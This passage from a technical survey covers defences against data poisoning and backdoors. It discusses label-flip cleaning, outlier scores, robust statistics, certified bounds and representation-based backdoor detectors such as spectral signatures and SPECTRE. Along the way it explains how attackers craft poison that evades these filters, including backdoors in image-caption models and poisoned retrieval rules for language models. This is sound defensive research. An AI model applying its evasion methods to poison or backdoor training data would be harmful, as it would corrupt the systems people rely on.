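| Data | TPR, strongest attack | FPR, strongest attack | FPR, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
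| TREC 2005 | 88.7% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 77.6% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| MNIST | 93.2% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| CIFAR10 | 92.9% | 16.3% | 2.7% |
| STL10 | 80.4% | 0.3% | 0% |

Li and colleagues report an FPR of 16.3% on CIFAR10, which means that the defence discarded about 3,250 of the 20,000 clean photographs along with about 3,700 of the 4,000 poisoned ones. Its precision was therefore only 53%. These figures are inconsistent with their statement that the defence falsely flagged almost no clean examples in 20 Newsgroups, CIFAR10 and STL10. The classifier's accuracy barely fell, perhaps because the discarded photographs were ambiguous or because enough clean ones remained.

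The FPR for CIFAR10 rose steadily with the strength of the attack, probably because the representation came from a network trained on the poisoned labels and so became less reliable as the attack grew. Li and colleagues also tried a representation from a network trained on the photographs without labels. With this representation, the FPR after the strongest attack fell to 7.9% and the TPR rose to 95.4%. However, it raised the FPR on unpoisoned data from 2.7% to 9.1%, and training the extra network took considerably more time.

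How the defence handled poison also depended on the representation. After the strongest CIFAR10 attack, it removed 33 of 82 components and revised none, which suggests that the network had already separated most of the poison into groups. With 6,000 poisoned emails, it removed 15 of 55 components and revised 18, because many components contained both poisoned and clean mail.

Recovery was weaker with many classes. On all 20 newsgroups, with every class poisoned, the defence raised accuracy from 39% to 63%, compared with 76% without an attack. On CIFAR100, which has 100 classes of photographs, it raised accuracy only from 46.9% to 48.6%, compared with 56.1% without an attack, so it recovered less than a fifth of the loss. This may be partly because the mixtures had fewer photographs per class to learn from, and partly because the representation came from a network that was wrong nearly half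 the time even on clean data.

The computation is practical at this scale. On a desktop computer with a good graphics card, the mixture defence took 78 seconds for the emails, about 13 minutes for 20 Newsgroups and about 5 minutes for CIFAR10, where training a ResNet took 14 minutes. The nearest-neighbour rule was much faster on text, at 3 seconds for 20 Newsgroups, but almost as slow as the mixture defence on CIFAR10.

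### What the defence removed from clean data

On the unpoisoned TREC emails, the defence wrongly flagged 789 as poisoned. These emails fitted the ham and spam mixtures about equally well, and a support vector machine trained on the other emails classified only 59% of them correctly, which is not much better than guessing. Discarding them raised the classifier's test accuracy from 95.2% to 96.8%.

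The published figures for this test do not agree. With 17,486 training emails after preprocessing, 789 false positives would be an FPR of 4.5%, but the paper's table gives 1.8%, or about 310 emails. Li and colleagues do not explain the difference.

These false positives matter more if the defender wants to know whether an attack took place. Li and colleagues propose treating a training set as poisoned if any example ends up in a class other than its label. By that rule, all of their five unpoisoned collections except STL10 would count as poisoned. The defence is therefore better at cleaning data than at detecting an attack. To use it for detection, a defender would have to set a higher threshold, which is difficult without clean data for comparison.

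The weakest attacks in these experiments had a poison rate of nearly 4%. With rarer poison, clean examples would make up a larger share of the examples the defence flags.

### Nearest neighbours, gradient shaping and gradient SVD

*Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) proposes the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each training example the most common label among its k nearest neighbours if a large enough share of them have it. Paudice and colleagues tested the rule on training sets of 100 examples in which an attacker flipped the most damaging labels. Flipping 20% of the labels multiplied the classification error by 2.8 to 6, and the rule brought the error close to its original level on all three data sets.

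The rule depends on k, and a defender in the embedded case could not tell which value to use. Paudice and colleagues chose k using a small trusted data set, and found that larger values worked better against heavy poisoning and smaller ones were slightly better when there was little or none. On MNIST, Li and colleagues found that the rule with k = 10 beat their own method, with a TPR of 98% and an FPR of 2% after the strongest attack. With k = 3, the TPR was 74%, and the support vector machine's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%.

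The rule's poor results on photographs may be due more to the representation than to the rule. Even without an attack, it flagged 46% of the clean CIFAR10 photographs and 50% of those in STL10. This is surprising because the representations came from networks that classify 86% and 90% of test photographs correctly, so most neighbours should have the same label. With the representation learned without labels, the rule's FPR after the strongest CIFAR10 attack fell from 45% to 7%. Its TPR was 97% and the classifier's accuracy was 86.5%, slightly better than with the BIC mixture on the same representation. For random label flips, a good representation seems to matter more than the choice between these two detectors.

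Gradient shaping leaves the poisoned examples in the training set and limits their influence. Each example's gradient indicates how to change the model's parameters to reduce the error on that example. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) found that poisoned examples tend to have larger gradients than clean ones and that their gradients tend to point in different directions. They used a training method from privacy research that caps the size of each gradient and adds random noise.

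In a test on two classes of clothing images, random label flips reduced accuracy by 2.8% in relative terms, and capping the gradients reduced this drop to 1.1%. Capping did not help against a stronger attack that used examples chosen to do the most damage, and a tight cap increased the drop in accuracy from 17.8% to 21.7%.

Li and colleagues may have underrated this method. They used a tight cap and added noise, but Hong and colleagues got their best result against random flips with a looser cap and found no benefit from noise. With Li and colleagues' settings, a recurrent neural network trained on unpoisoned newsgroup posts was only 26% accurate, compared with 81% after ordinary training. The settings evidently ruined the training, so their test is weak evidence about how well the method resists poisoning. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025) also keeps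 all the data but uses a different method, training the classifier to withstand flipped labels.

The gradient SVD method, *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018), is based on a similar observation. To have much effect, poisoned examples need large gradients that point in roughly the same direction. Sever trains a model, computes every example's gradient and uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the direction in which the gradients vary most. To calculate an example's outlier score, it subtracts the average gradient from the example's gradient and squares the component along that direction. Sever then discards the examples with the highest scores, retrains the model and repeats the process.

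Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever on emails from the Enron corporation, using attacks designed to get past outlier tests. The classifier's error was 3% without poison. With 1% poison, the error was at most 7.3% after Sever, while each of the other defences had a worst-case error of at least 13.4%. With 3% poison, some attacks raised the error to 13.5% after two rounds of filtering. The initial model had classified some of the poisoned examples correctly, so their gradients were zero and Sever missed them. Once Sever had removed other poisoned examples, these stood out, and a third round reduced the error to at most 7.4%.

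Sever did much worse in Li and colleagues' tests, even though they gave it the true poison rate. On 20 Newsgroups under the strongest attack, it found 49% of the poison for the support vector machine and flagged 14% of the clean posts. Random flips between five classes push a classifier in many directions, so the single direction that Sever examines in each round probably captures only part of the attack. Li and colleagues describe Sever as suitable only for linear classifiers and applied it only to the output layer of their ResNets, whereas Diakonikolas and colleagues present it as a method for neural networks too. The comparison shows that the BIC mixture is better against random label flips, but not which method is better against the coordinated attacks Sever was built for.

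### When poison has no better class

The search can catch a poisoned example only if another class explains it better than its own. If a batch of gibberish labelled "spam" formed its own spam component, no ham component would fit it as well, so the defence would keep it, as it kept the unusual 3 in the worked example.

Label flips meet the condition best when the attacker picks typical examples. Li and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the defence and flips only the labels of ambiguous newsgroup posts, those closest to the boundary between classes. The TPR fell from 87% to 68%. Because classifiers are less accurate on such posts anyway, flipping them reduced overall accuracy less, to 79% rather than 73%. On the most ambiguous fifth of the test posts, however, accuracy was lower, at 62% rather than 69%. After filtering, it rose to 82%, so the defence was still useful despite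 its lower TPR.

Other filters have failed more completely against poison that lies close to clean data. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) describes an attack on malware detectors that uses working program files resembling normal ones as poison. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 92% of the time on average when the labels came from a group of 13 antivirus products. Discarding the most suspicious 5% of each class made little difference in most cases. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) reports that Sever and similar defences also failed for models that predict a number when the attacker kept the poison close to the clean data. Neither paper tested the BIC mixture, but it also relies on poisoned data being separable from clean data.

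Clean-label poison is even harder to remove. Li and colleagues tested one such attack on CIFAR10, which changed photographs in ways people couldn't see but shifted the network's representations of them towards another class. The poisoned network misclassified 93% of the attacker's chosen test images. Filtering the training data with the nearest-neighbour rule reduced this to 61%, and filtering it with the defence reduced it to 46%, which may still be enough for the attacker. The defence had some effect because the network's representations, unlike the photographs themselves, contained some evidence that the labels were wrong.

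Li and colleagues exclude backdoors. A picture of a dog with a small patch and the label "cat" still looks mostly like a dog, but a network trained on such pictures learns to respond to the patch, so it may give them representations similar to those of real cats. The mixture model would then probably leave them where they are.

The mixtures also have to describe the clean data reasonably well, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they may not. They warn that permanently removing a component can lose useful information if many of its examples are clean, and suggest reducing its weight instead.

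### Data without class labels

The defence needs a class label for every example, though not a label marking it as clean or poisoned. Most of the text used to train language models has no class labels. A defender could fit one large mixture to a collection of web pages, and minimising BIC might give a set of similar poisoned pages their own component. But without class labels, the defender could not check whether those pages fit another class better than their own, so the component would look much like one containing recipes or football reports.

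Some fine-tuning data come closer to what the defence requires. Developers often train language models on pairs of answers in which a person has marked one as better, and an attacker who swaps those marks is flipping labels. The BIC search could in principle look for rejected answers that resemble accepted ones, but a mixture fitted to the answers alone would ignore the question, and the quality of an answer depends on the question. The search would be less useful against an attacker who plants the name of an animal in every short verse, because the poisoned examples are still verses and no other category of training example describes them better.

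## Scoring single examples as outliers

An outlier score can flag poison that the BIC search would keep, such as gibberish labelled "spam", because an example only has to lie far from ordinary spam to be flagged. The drawback is that most scores compare each example separately with an estimate of normal data that includes the attacker's examples.

### Six common scores

Let x be the list of numbers that describes an example, y its label, and μ_y the average of all training examples with that label. The simplest score is the distance from the class centre:

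distance score = ‖x − μ_y‖

This treats every feature as equally important. The slab score counts only the direction that separates the two classes:

slab score = |(μ₊ − μ₋) · (x − μ_y)|

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the two class centres, and the dot means multiplying the two lists feature by feature and adding the results. Examples that pass lie between two parallel planes, which gives the score its name.

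The two scores can disagree. Suppose a filter counts only words about money and words about sport. The average ham email has 1 money word and 3 sports words, and the average spam email has 5 and 3. Two emails labelled "spam" then score as follows:

| Email | Money words | Sports words | Distance score | Slab score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 16 |

A is the more suspicious email by distance, but by the slab score A is normal and B is suspicious. B looks exactly like average ham, so it is more likely to be a label flip, while A may just be spam about football betting. But A's slab score would still be zero if it had a thousand sports words, so a defender has reason to use both measures.

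The loss score measures how badly a classifier trained on all the data fits each example. For a linear support vector machine with parameters θ, and labels written as +1 and −1, it is

loss score = max(0, 1 − y θ·x)

The score is zero for an example well on the correct side of the boundary and grows steadily with distance on the wrong side. It resembles the slab score but uses a direction learned in training.

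The subspace score assumes that clean data vary mainly in a few directions. Singular value decomposition finds the k most important directions, which form the columns of a matrix V, and the score is the length of whatever they leave out:

subspace score = ‖x − VVᵀx‖

The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbour. It assumes nothing about the overall shape of a class.

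Isolation forest, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2008, uses random splits instead of distances. The algorithm takes a random sample of n examples, picks a feature at random, divides the sample at a random value of that feature, and keeps dividing until each example is alone. Unusual examples tend to need few splits. If h(x) is the average number of splits over many such trees, and c(n) is the number that an ordinary example needs, then

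isolation score = 2^(−h(x)/c(n))

For samples of 256 examples, c(n) is about 10.2. An example isolated after an average of four splits scores 0.76, and one that takes 10.2 splits scores 0.5.

None of these formulas determines how high a score must be for an example to count as poison. Defenders often discard a fixed share of examples, such as the highest-scoring 5% of each class, whether or not the training set contains poison.

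### Masking

Outliers can distort an estimate so much that they no longer look unusual, which statisticians call masking. Suppose that a share ε of a class is poison, all of it at distance D from the clean centre, and that the clean examples have a standard deviation of 1 in that direction. The poison moves the average by εD and also inflates the standard deviation. Measured in the new standard deviations, its distance from the new average is

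(1 − ε)D ÷ √[(1 − ε) + ε(1 − ε)D²]

This stays below √[(1 − ε)/ε] however large D is. When ε is 10%, the limit is 3, so a rule that discards everything more than three standard deviations from the average cannot catch the poison. When ε is 3%, the limit is 5.7, and the rule works if the poison is far enough away.

In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) used the distance and slab tests together to defend a classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s against poison equal to 30% of the clean data. When the defender knew the true class centres, no attack they tried raised the error above 4%. When the defender estimated the centres from the poisoned data, the error reached 40%. The poison had moved one centre far enough to rotate the slab, which let poisoned examples sit well beyond the centre of the opposite class. With poison at 5% of the clean data or less,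 the estimated centres were still safe to use.

A defender with trusted data can avoid masking. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) considers a defender who fits the distance and slab scores to a clean starting set that the attacker cannot alter. In the embedded case, the defender has no such set but can refit repeatedly. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) describes Trim, which does this for models that predict a number. Trim fits the model to part of the data, refits it to the examples with the smallest errors, and repeats until the selection stops changing. This weakens poison that fits badly at the start, but poison that fits well may remain in the selection throughout.

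### Robust estimates of the mean and covariance

For a single feature, the median largely solves the problem. If 10% of the data is poison, the median of a Gaussian feature moves by at most 0.14 standard deviations, however extreme the poison is. With d features, taking the median of each one separately can give a total error of order ε√d, where ε is the fraction of the data that is poison, because the small errors add up.

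Discarding distant points doesn't help much either, as Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) explain in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*. If the d features are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, a typical clean example lies about √d from the centre, or about 100 when there are 10,000 features. An attacker who controls 1% of the data can put every poisoned example at distance 100 in the same direction, which moves the average by one standard deviation without making any example unusually distant.

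The defender can detect this attack from the variance. To move the average by δ in some direction, the poison must lie an average of δ/ε from the true centre in that direction, which adds about ε(δ/ε)², or δ²/ε, to the variance. In the example, the variance in the attacked direction is about 100 instead of 1. Poison scattered in random directions at the same distance could be impossible to tell from clean data, but its effects on the average would mostly cancel. The defender therefore only has to find poison that pushes the average in a common direction.

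Diakonikolas and Kane describe an iterative filter based on this argument:

1. Compute the mean and covariance of the remaining examples.
2. Find the direction in which they vary most.
3. If the variance in that direction is no larger than clean data could plausibly produce, stop and use the mean.
4. Otherwise, score each example by its squared distance from the mean in that direction, discard some of the highest scorers, and return to step 1.

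One version of the algorithm draws the cut-off in step 4 at random, in a way that removes on average at least as many poisoned examples as clean ones. *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2022) gives a version whose running time is nearly proportional to the size of the data set.

The guarantee requires the clean data to be stable, meaning that discarding any small share of them hardly changes their mean or their variance in any direction. The achievable error depends on how often clean data take extreme values:

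| Assumption about the clean data | Order of the error in the mean | Value for ε = 1%, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of at most 1 in every direction | √ε | 0.10 |
| Variance of 1 in every direction, bounded fourth moments | ε^(3/4) | 0.03 |
| Variance of 1 in every direction, tails no heavier than a Gaussian's | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.02 |

None of these errors grows with the number of features, but a particular filter may do worse than the best possible rate. *A Unified Approach to Robust Mean Estimation* (2019) analyses a filter whose error is of order √ε where ε^(3/4) is possible. No method can get below order ε, even with Gaussian data and an unlimited sample, because an attacker can add different poison to two clean distributions with slightly different means and make the resulting mixtures identical.

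The covariance is an average of products of pairs of features, so similar filters can estimate it under stronger assumptions. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE, two defences against backdoors, apply related ideas to a network's representations.

Step 3 is hard in practice because the defender has to know how much variance is normal. Sever, which applies the filter to each example's gradient, has the same problem. Its guarantee assumes that the clean examples' gradients have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, whatever the model's parameters. Under this assumption, Sever has at least a 90% chance of finding parameters at which the average clean gradient is of order σ√ε, close to a point where training on clean data could have stopped. Diakonikolas and colleagues acknowledge that real data often have a few directions of large variance. In a mailbox, one such direction might separate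 business mail from family mail, and the filter could discard the emails at either end.

The guarantee is also loose. For support vector machines and logistic regression, the extra loss is of order ε^(1/4), or about 0.3 for 1% poison, ignoring constants. The experimental results look better. On a task of predicting drug activity, Diakonikolas and colleagues added poison designed to fool simpler scores, in an amount equal to 10% of the clean data. The mean squared error was 1.42 with Sever and between 1.51 and 2.33 with the alternatives, compared with 1.23 without poison. Most of the simpler defences did worse than no filtering because they discarded mainly clean data, which increased the poison's influence.

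### Poison that passes every test

Koh and colleagues, whose 2018 study came out in a journal in 2022, designed poison to get past the distance, slab, loss, subspace and nearest-neighbour scores. They added an amount equal to 3% of the clean data and ran each defence separately. Every defence discarded the highest-scoring 5% of each class, which was more examples in total than the attacker had added. The last column below gives the error of a linear support vector machine under whichever defence did best.

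| Data | Features | Error without poison | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 5,116 | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB film reviews | 89,527 | 12% | 29% |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 2,048 | 1% | 8% |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 784 | 0.7% | little change |

Concentrating the poison in a few places defeats three of the scores. Near-copies pass the neighbour test, as the airline confirmations did. They can also pull one of the subspace's main directions towards themselves, and their loss is lower because a classifier is more likely to fit a group than a lone example. The neighbour and subspace tests were useless here, because the attacks would have done just as much damage if the attacker had ignored those tests.

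The distance and slab tests are harder to evade this way, because 3% poison barely moves the class centres. But an example can stay within both thresholds and still pull the classifier in a harmful direction, and there are many ways to do this when the data have thousands of features. The attacker then needs many examples that all pull the same way.

An attacker can bunch the poison together in this setting without weakening the attack. Koh and colleagues prove that, for two-class support vector machines and logistic regression, two distinct examples repeated many times can produce any classifier that a more varied set could. The proof assumes a fixed filter whose accepted region for each class is convex, meaning it contains every point between any two of its points.

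Standard training minimises a loss that has no upper limit, so a few examples far on the wrong side of the boundary can outweigh many ordinary ones. This is how 3% poison can add 21 percentage points of error. If training directly minimised the number of mistakes, that much poison could add only about three points of error on the training data.

The result applies to linear classifiers and to an attacker who knows the clean training data, the test data, the defence and the training procedure. When the defender used a different training algorithm or loss function from the one the attacker expected, the loss score prevented much of the damage, but the other four scores did not. None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried, many of which ignored defences, got past all five scores, so the scores may still catch a careless attacker.

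Sever got better results on the Enron emails against attacks from the same study, but Koh and colleagues had not designed those attacks to evade Sever. They also did not test a mixture model, which might isolate such tightly bunched poison.

### Certified bounds on the damage

Tests against known attacks can't rule out a better attack. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore calculated a limit on the damage from any poison that passes a given filter. Take any classifier θ, and let ε here be the amount of poison divided by the amount of clean data. Then, approximately,

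worst-case loss ≤ average loss of θ on clean data + ε × highest loss of θ on any example the filter accepts

The right-hand side is the largest combined loss that θ could have on the clean and poisoned data. Training minimises the combined loss, so the trained classifier's cannot be higher than θ's, and its loss on the clean data alone cannot exceed its combined loss. The algorithm searches for the θ that gives the lowest upper bound.

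Suppose θ has an average clean loss of 0.03 and no accepted example has a loss above 0.2. If the amount of poison equals 30% of the clean data, the limit is 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.09. A misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so at most 9% of clean examples can be misclassified.

The bound assumes that the test data resembles the clean training data and that the filter doesn't discard clean examples that matter for the model. It also requires a convex loss, which excludes neural networks. For a filter that uses the true class centres, Steinhardt and colleagues certified an error of at most 7% on the handwritten digits and 10% on the dogs and fish, even with 30% poison.

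Film reviews were much harder to protect. Just 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. The filter used the true centres, so masking cannot explain the failure. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute it to the many words that don't indicate whether a review is positive or negative, which enlarge the region the filter accepts without moving the classes further apart.

Computing the certificate requires clean data. A designer can use the certificate to help choose a filter before collecting data from the public, but a defender in the embedded case can't use it to determine whether the data they already have are safe.

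### Outlier scores for neural networks

With neural networks, the defender can also score other quantities, such as gradients and representations. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) studies attacks that make small changes to many photographs so that the network misclassifies one chosen target. In one test where the network was trained from scratch, only 8% of the 500 poisoned photographs were responsible for the attack's success. That 8% didn't have the highest losses, and discarding high-loss photographs mostly removed clean ones.

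Early in training, the gradients of the effective photographs moved away from those of their class and from one another, probably because each photograph started from a different picture. The defence, called EPIC, repeatedly selects representative examples of each class, assigns every other example to the representative with the most similar gradient, and drops any representative with no other examples assigned to it. EPIC is in effect a neighbour test on gradients, and it works because this attacker, unlike the one in Koh and colleagues' study, cannot easily bunch the poison together. Han and colleagues still used EPIC as a comparison method in 2026.

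The older scores can also work well on representations. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, tested them on 2.3 million images and captions from the web. They trained a model on the poisoned data, computed a representation of each image, and compared it with the others in a random batch of 1,024.

Poisoned images that are near-copies of one another have close neighbours, so they may not look like outliers. Comparing images only within small batches avoids this problem when poisoned images are rare. At a poison rate of 0.01%, a batch of 1,000 images contains 0.1 poisoned images on average, so a poisoned image's nearest neighbours are almost always clean and far away. Its neighbour distance falls sharply as the poison rate rises, although Huang and colleagues report that scores of this type still worked at rates of up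 to 10%.

They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a random poisoned example scores higher than a random clean one. A coin toss would give 50%. The table covers a small patch used as a trigger, on two types of image network:

| Attack and network | Poison rate | Attack success rate | AUC, nearest neighbour | AUC, isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered captions, ResNet-50 | 0.01% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
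| Original captions, ResNet-50 | 0.07% | 95% | 96.8% | 94.0% |
| Altered captions, ViT-B-16 | 0.1% | 99.8% | 98.5% | 88.4% |
| Original captions, ViT-B-16 | 0.07% | 19% | 69.2% | 54.7% |

Even the best AUC leaves many false alarms. With the nearest-neighbour score in the top row, about 5,700 clean images outrank the average poisoned one, and there are only about 230 poisoned images. That many false alarms may be acceptable for web data. Huang and colleagues used a refined score that compares each image's neighbour distance with those of its neighbours. They found that discarding 1% of the data was enough to stop the patch attack, and that discarding 10% hardly affected the model's ordinary accuracy. But they used existing attacks that nobody had adapted to these scores, so their results don't contradict those of Koh and colleagues.

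The same score also flagged 798 similar pictures of birthday cakes, all with the same caption, that no known attacker had planted. Huang and colleagues recovered a trigger pattern from a model trained on this data, and adding it to other pictures produced the associated answer 92% of the time. The cakes have hundreds of close neighbours in the full data set, but a batch of 1,024 contains fewer than one of them on average.

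Sampling helps only if the poison lies away from the clean data. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) tested outlier scores on rules that a language model looks up when it answers, rather than on training data. The 24 poisoned rules lay near the centre of the queries they were meant to match. The local outlier factor, a neighbour-based score, found none of them, and isolation forest found 13.

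## Finding poisoned groups in a network's internal representations

Suppose an attacker changes one pixel in some photographs of trucks and labels them "deer". Photographs of deer differ so much in lighting, pose and background that neither the pixel nor the truck makes these pictures stand out in the raw data. But when a network is trained to classify them as deer, the altered pixel, or trigger, is the most reliable clue to their label. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) argues that training therefore amplifies the trigger. Poisoned and clean pictures that are hard to separate in the raw data can then end up far apart in the network's representations.

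In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) poisoned 10% of each class in a set of handwritten digits, then used the same clustering method on the raw pixels and on the network's internal representations. The method separated poisoned from clean pictures with 59% accuracy on the pixels and 99.97% on the representations.

Other experiments suggest that the trigger alone can determine the network's answer. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained networks on traffic sign images, including 200 poisoned ones, all from one class. When they put the trigger on random images that belonged to no class, the networks gave 98.7% of them the attacker's label.

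Latent separability is the assumption that poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in a trained network's representations. The four methods below rely on it in different ways. In each, the defender trains a network on the untrusted data, records the representation of every training example, looks for a suspicious group within each class, removes it and retrains. All four need class labels. In the formulas below, ε is the poisoned share of one class.

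### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues' method has four steps:

1. Record the outputs, or activations, of the network's last hidden layer for each example.
2. Reduce them to ten numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for directions that vary independently of one another.
3. Split each class into two groups with 2-means, which chooses two centres to minimise the total squared distance from each example to the nearer centre.
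4. Decide whether either group is poison.

The fourth step is necessary because 2-means splits every class, poisoned or not. Chen and colleagues proposed three tests for this step, the simplest of which compares the sizes of the two groups. Clean classes split fairly evenly, with the smaller group never below 30% of the class, while a class with 15% poison split into groups of about 15% and 85%.

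Another test uses the silhouette score, which measures how compact and well separated the groups are. For each example, let a be its average distance from the rest of its group and b its average distance from the other group:

silhouette = (b − a) ÷ max(a, b)

The average is near zero for an arbitrary split and near one for two tight, distant groups. Poisoned classes scored 0.09 to 0.33 and clean ones 0.07 to 0.11, so no threshold separated them perfectly.

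In the most reliable test, the defender trains a new network without the suspicious group, then uses it to classify that group. If the new network assigns more of the examples to some other class than to their given label, the group is probably poison. The number assigned to the given label divided by the number assigned to the other class was at most 0.13 for poisoned groups and at least 3.5 for clean ones.

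The method found nearly all the poison in the digits and all of it in sets of traffic signs and film reviews. It needs no clean data, but the size test needs an upper limit on the fraction of a class that could be poisoned, and the silhouette test assumes that at most half of the class is poisoned. Poison made up 10% to 33% of the target class in these experiments, and a simple calculation suggests that smaller groups are much harder to find.

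If the poison lies at distance D from the clean centre, isolating it reduces the average squared distance by ε(1 − ε)D². But 2-means can also split the clean examples in half across their widest direction. If they follow a Gaussian with standard deviation σ in that direction, that split reduces the average by about 0.64(1 − ε)σ². Isolating the poison gives the larger reduction only if D is more than about 2.5σ when ε is 10%, 8σ when it is 1%, and 25σ when it is 0.1%.

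### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues' method gives each example an outlier score instead of splitting the class. Let r be an example's representation, r̄ the class average, and v the direction in which the class varies most, which singular value decomposition finds:

score = [(r − r̄) · v]²

The defender removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains the network. This is close to running one round of the iterative filter from robust statistics on the network's representations.

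The method works if the poison determines the direction v. A poisoned group at distance D adds ε(1 − ε)D² to the variance in its direction. When Tran and colleagues added poisoned pictures of cars to a class of cats, the largest singular value, which measures the spread along v, rose from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031.

They also proved a condition under which the method works. If neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction, and

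D² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then some threshold on the score catches all but a share ε of the poison and flags less than a share ε of the clean examples. The required distance is 7.7σ at a poison rate of 10% and 24σ at 1%. Tran and colleagues made no effort to find the smallest constant, so the method may work at shorter distances, but the distance still has to grow as the poison becomes rarer.

The main tests of the method used CIFAR-10, whose training set has 5,000 images in each of ten classes. When one class contained 250 poisoned images, at most 57 remained after filtering, and often none did. With 500, at most seven remained. The attack's success rate on the retrained network was within one percentage point of its rate on a network trained on clean data. The method still worked when cats and dogs were merged into a more varied class of "pets".

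The defender must supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples. The algorithm removes 1.5 times that number from every class, because it has no test for which class is poisoned. With a limit of 250, it removes 3,750 images across CIFAR-10's ten classes, and at least 3,500 of them are clean.

### SPECTRE

Spectral signatures can fail if the examples vary more in some other direction than in the one that separates poison from clean examples. Suppose clean representations have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and 5% of the class is poison shifted 6 units from the clean mean in the second direction. The poison raises the variance there from 1 to about 2.7, far below the 100 in the first. Spectral signatures would score the examples along the first direction and miss the poison.

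If the defender knew the clean standard deviations, they could divide each direction by its own. The variances would then be 1 and 2.7, and the poison would stand out. This rescaling is called whitening. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, use it in five steps:

1. Keep only the k directions in which the class varies most.
2. Estimate the mean μ and covariance Σ of the clean examples with a robust method, which limits the influence of the poison.
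3. Whiten each representation h by computing z = Σ^(−1/2)(h − μ).
4. Score each example.
5. Remove the highest scorers, again one and a half times the supposed number of poisoned examples.

The covariance needs to be estimated robustly, because whitening with the ordinary covariance would reduce both variances in the example to 1, and neither direction would stand out. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) gives a theoretical case in which filtering with ordinary whitening, or with none, doesn't reduce the share of poison. In one test by Hayase and colleagues, which used faint stripes as the trigger, the method removed 2 of the 250 poisoned pictures without whitening, 105 with ordinary whitening and 248 with robust whitening.

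The score in step 4 is a compromise between total distance and distance in a single direction:

score = zᵀQz ÷ trace(Q), where Q = exp[α(C − I) ÷ (‖C‖ − 1)]

C is the covariance of the whitened data, I is the identity matrix and ‖C‖ is the largest variance in any direction. With α = 0, all directions count equally. As α grows, the score depends more on the direction of greatest variance. Hayase and colleagues set α to 4. In a test with 500 poisoned pictures, this setting left none in the data, while using only the direction of greatest variance left 118.

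Using a small number of directions, k, may exclude the poison's direction, but a large k makes the covariance hard to estimate. SPECTRE tries many values and chooses the one with the highest average score after whitening with the examples it would keep. Choosing k this way removed at least 87% of the poison in every test used to compare choices of k, whereas fixing k at 20 removed none in the worst case. The average score also indicates which class is poisoned, so SPECTRE does not have to remove examples from every class.

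The next table shows Hayase and colleagues' results for a one-pixel trigger in a class with 5,000 clean pictures. Each method removed 1.5 times as many pictures as the attacker had added.

| Poisoned pictures | Attack success, no defence | Removed by clustering | Removed by spectral signatures | Removed by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94% | 375 | 471 | 500 |
| 250 | 89% | 54 | 103 | 249 |
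| 125 | 63% | 11 | 0 | 122 |
| 62 | 33% | 2 | 0 | 59 |
| 31 | 8% | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 15 | 0.1% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With 125 poisoned pictures, spectral signatures removed only clean ones, and the attack success rate rose from 63% to 83%. Clustering did badly even though the experimenters specified which of the two groups contained more poison. However, they used an earlier layer and a different method of reducing dimensions than Chen and colleagues, who had found that their own choices worked better. The table may therefore understate how well clustering can work.

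SPECTRE generally failed only when the poison was too rare for the attack to succeed, but for some pairs of classes it failed even though the attack worked. With one pair, where the attacker used three variants of the trigger, SPECTRE removed 374 of 500 poisoned pictures and the attack still succeeded 58% of the time. With another, it removed 1 of 125 and the attack succeeded 67% of the time. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the network's representations of poisoned and clean pictures had already merged by the layer they examined.

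SPECTRE needs no clean data, but the defender has to supply the poison rate. The theory behind its covariance estimate also requires on the order of k²/ε² examples, where k is the number of directions and ε is the poison rate. For 20 directions and 5% poison, that is about 160,000 examples, ignoring constants. Only about 5,000 are available, so the theory does not guarantee SPECTRE's good results.

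### SCAn

Tang and colleagues' method, SCAn (statistical contamination analyzer), fits one group and then two to each class. It assumes that a representation is the sum of two parts:

r = μ + e

The vector μ is the centre of the class, and e is the variation within it. In a set of faces, μ would describe the person, and e the pose, expression and lighting. SCAn assumes that e has the same covariance S in every class, since anyone can smile or turn their head. A poisoned class has two centres, one for its clean examples and one for the poison.

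SCAn works as follows:

1. Estimate S from a small clean data set, using an EM algorithm.
2. Fit one centre, μ, to each class.
3. Divide the class into two random groups, estimate their centres, and reassign each example to the nearer centre, measuring distance relative to S. Repeat until the groups stop changing.
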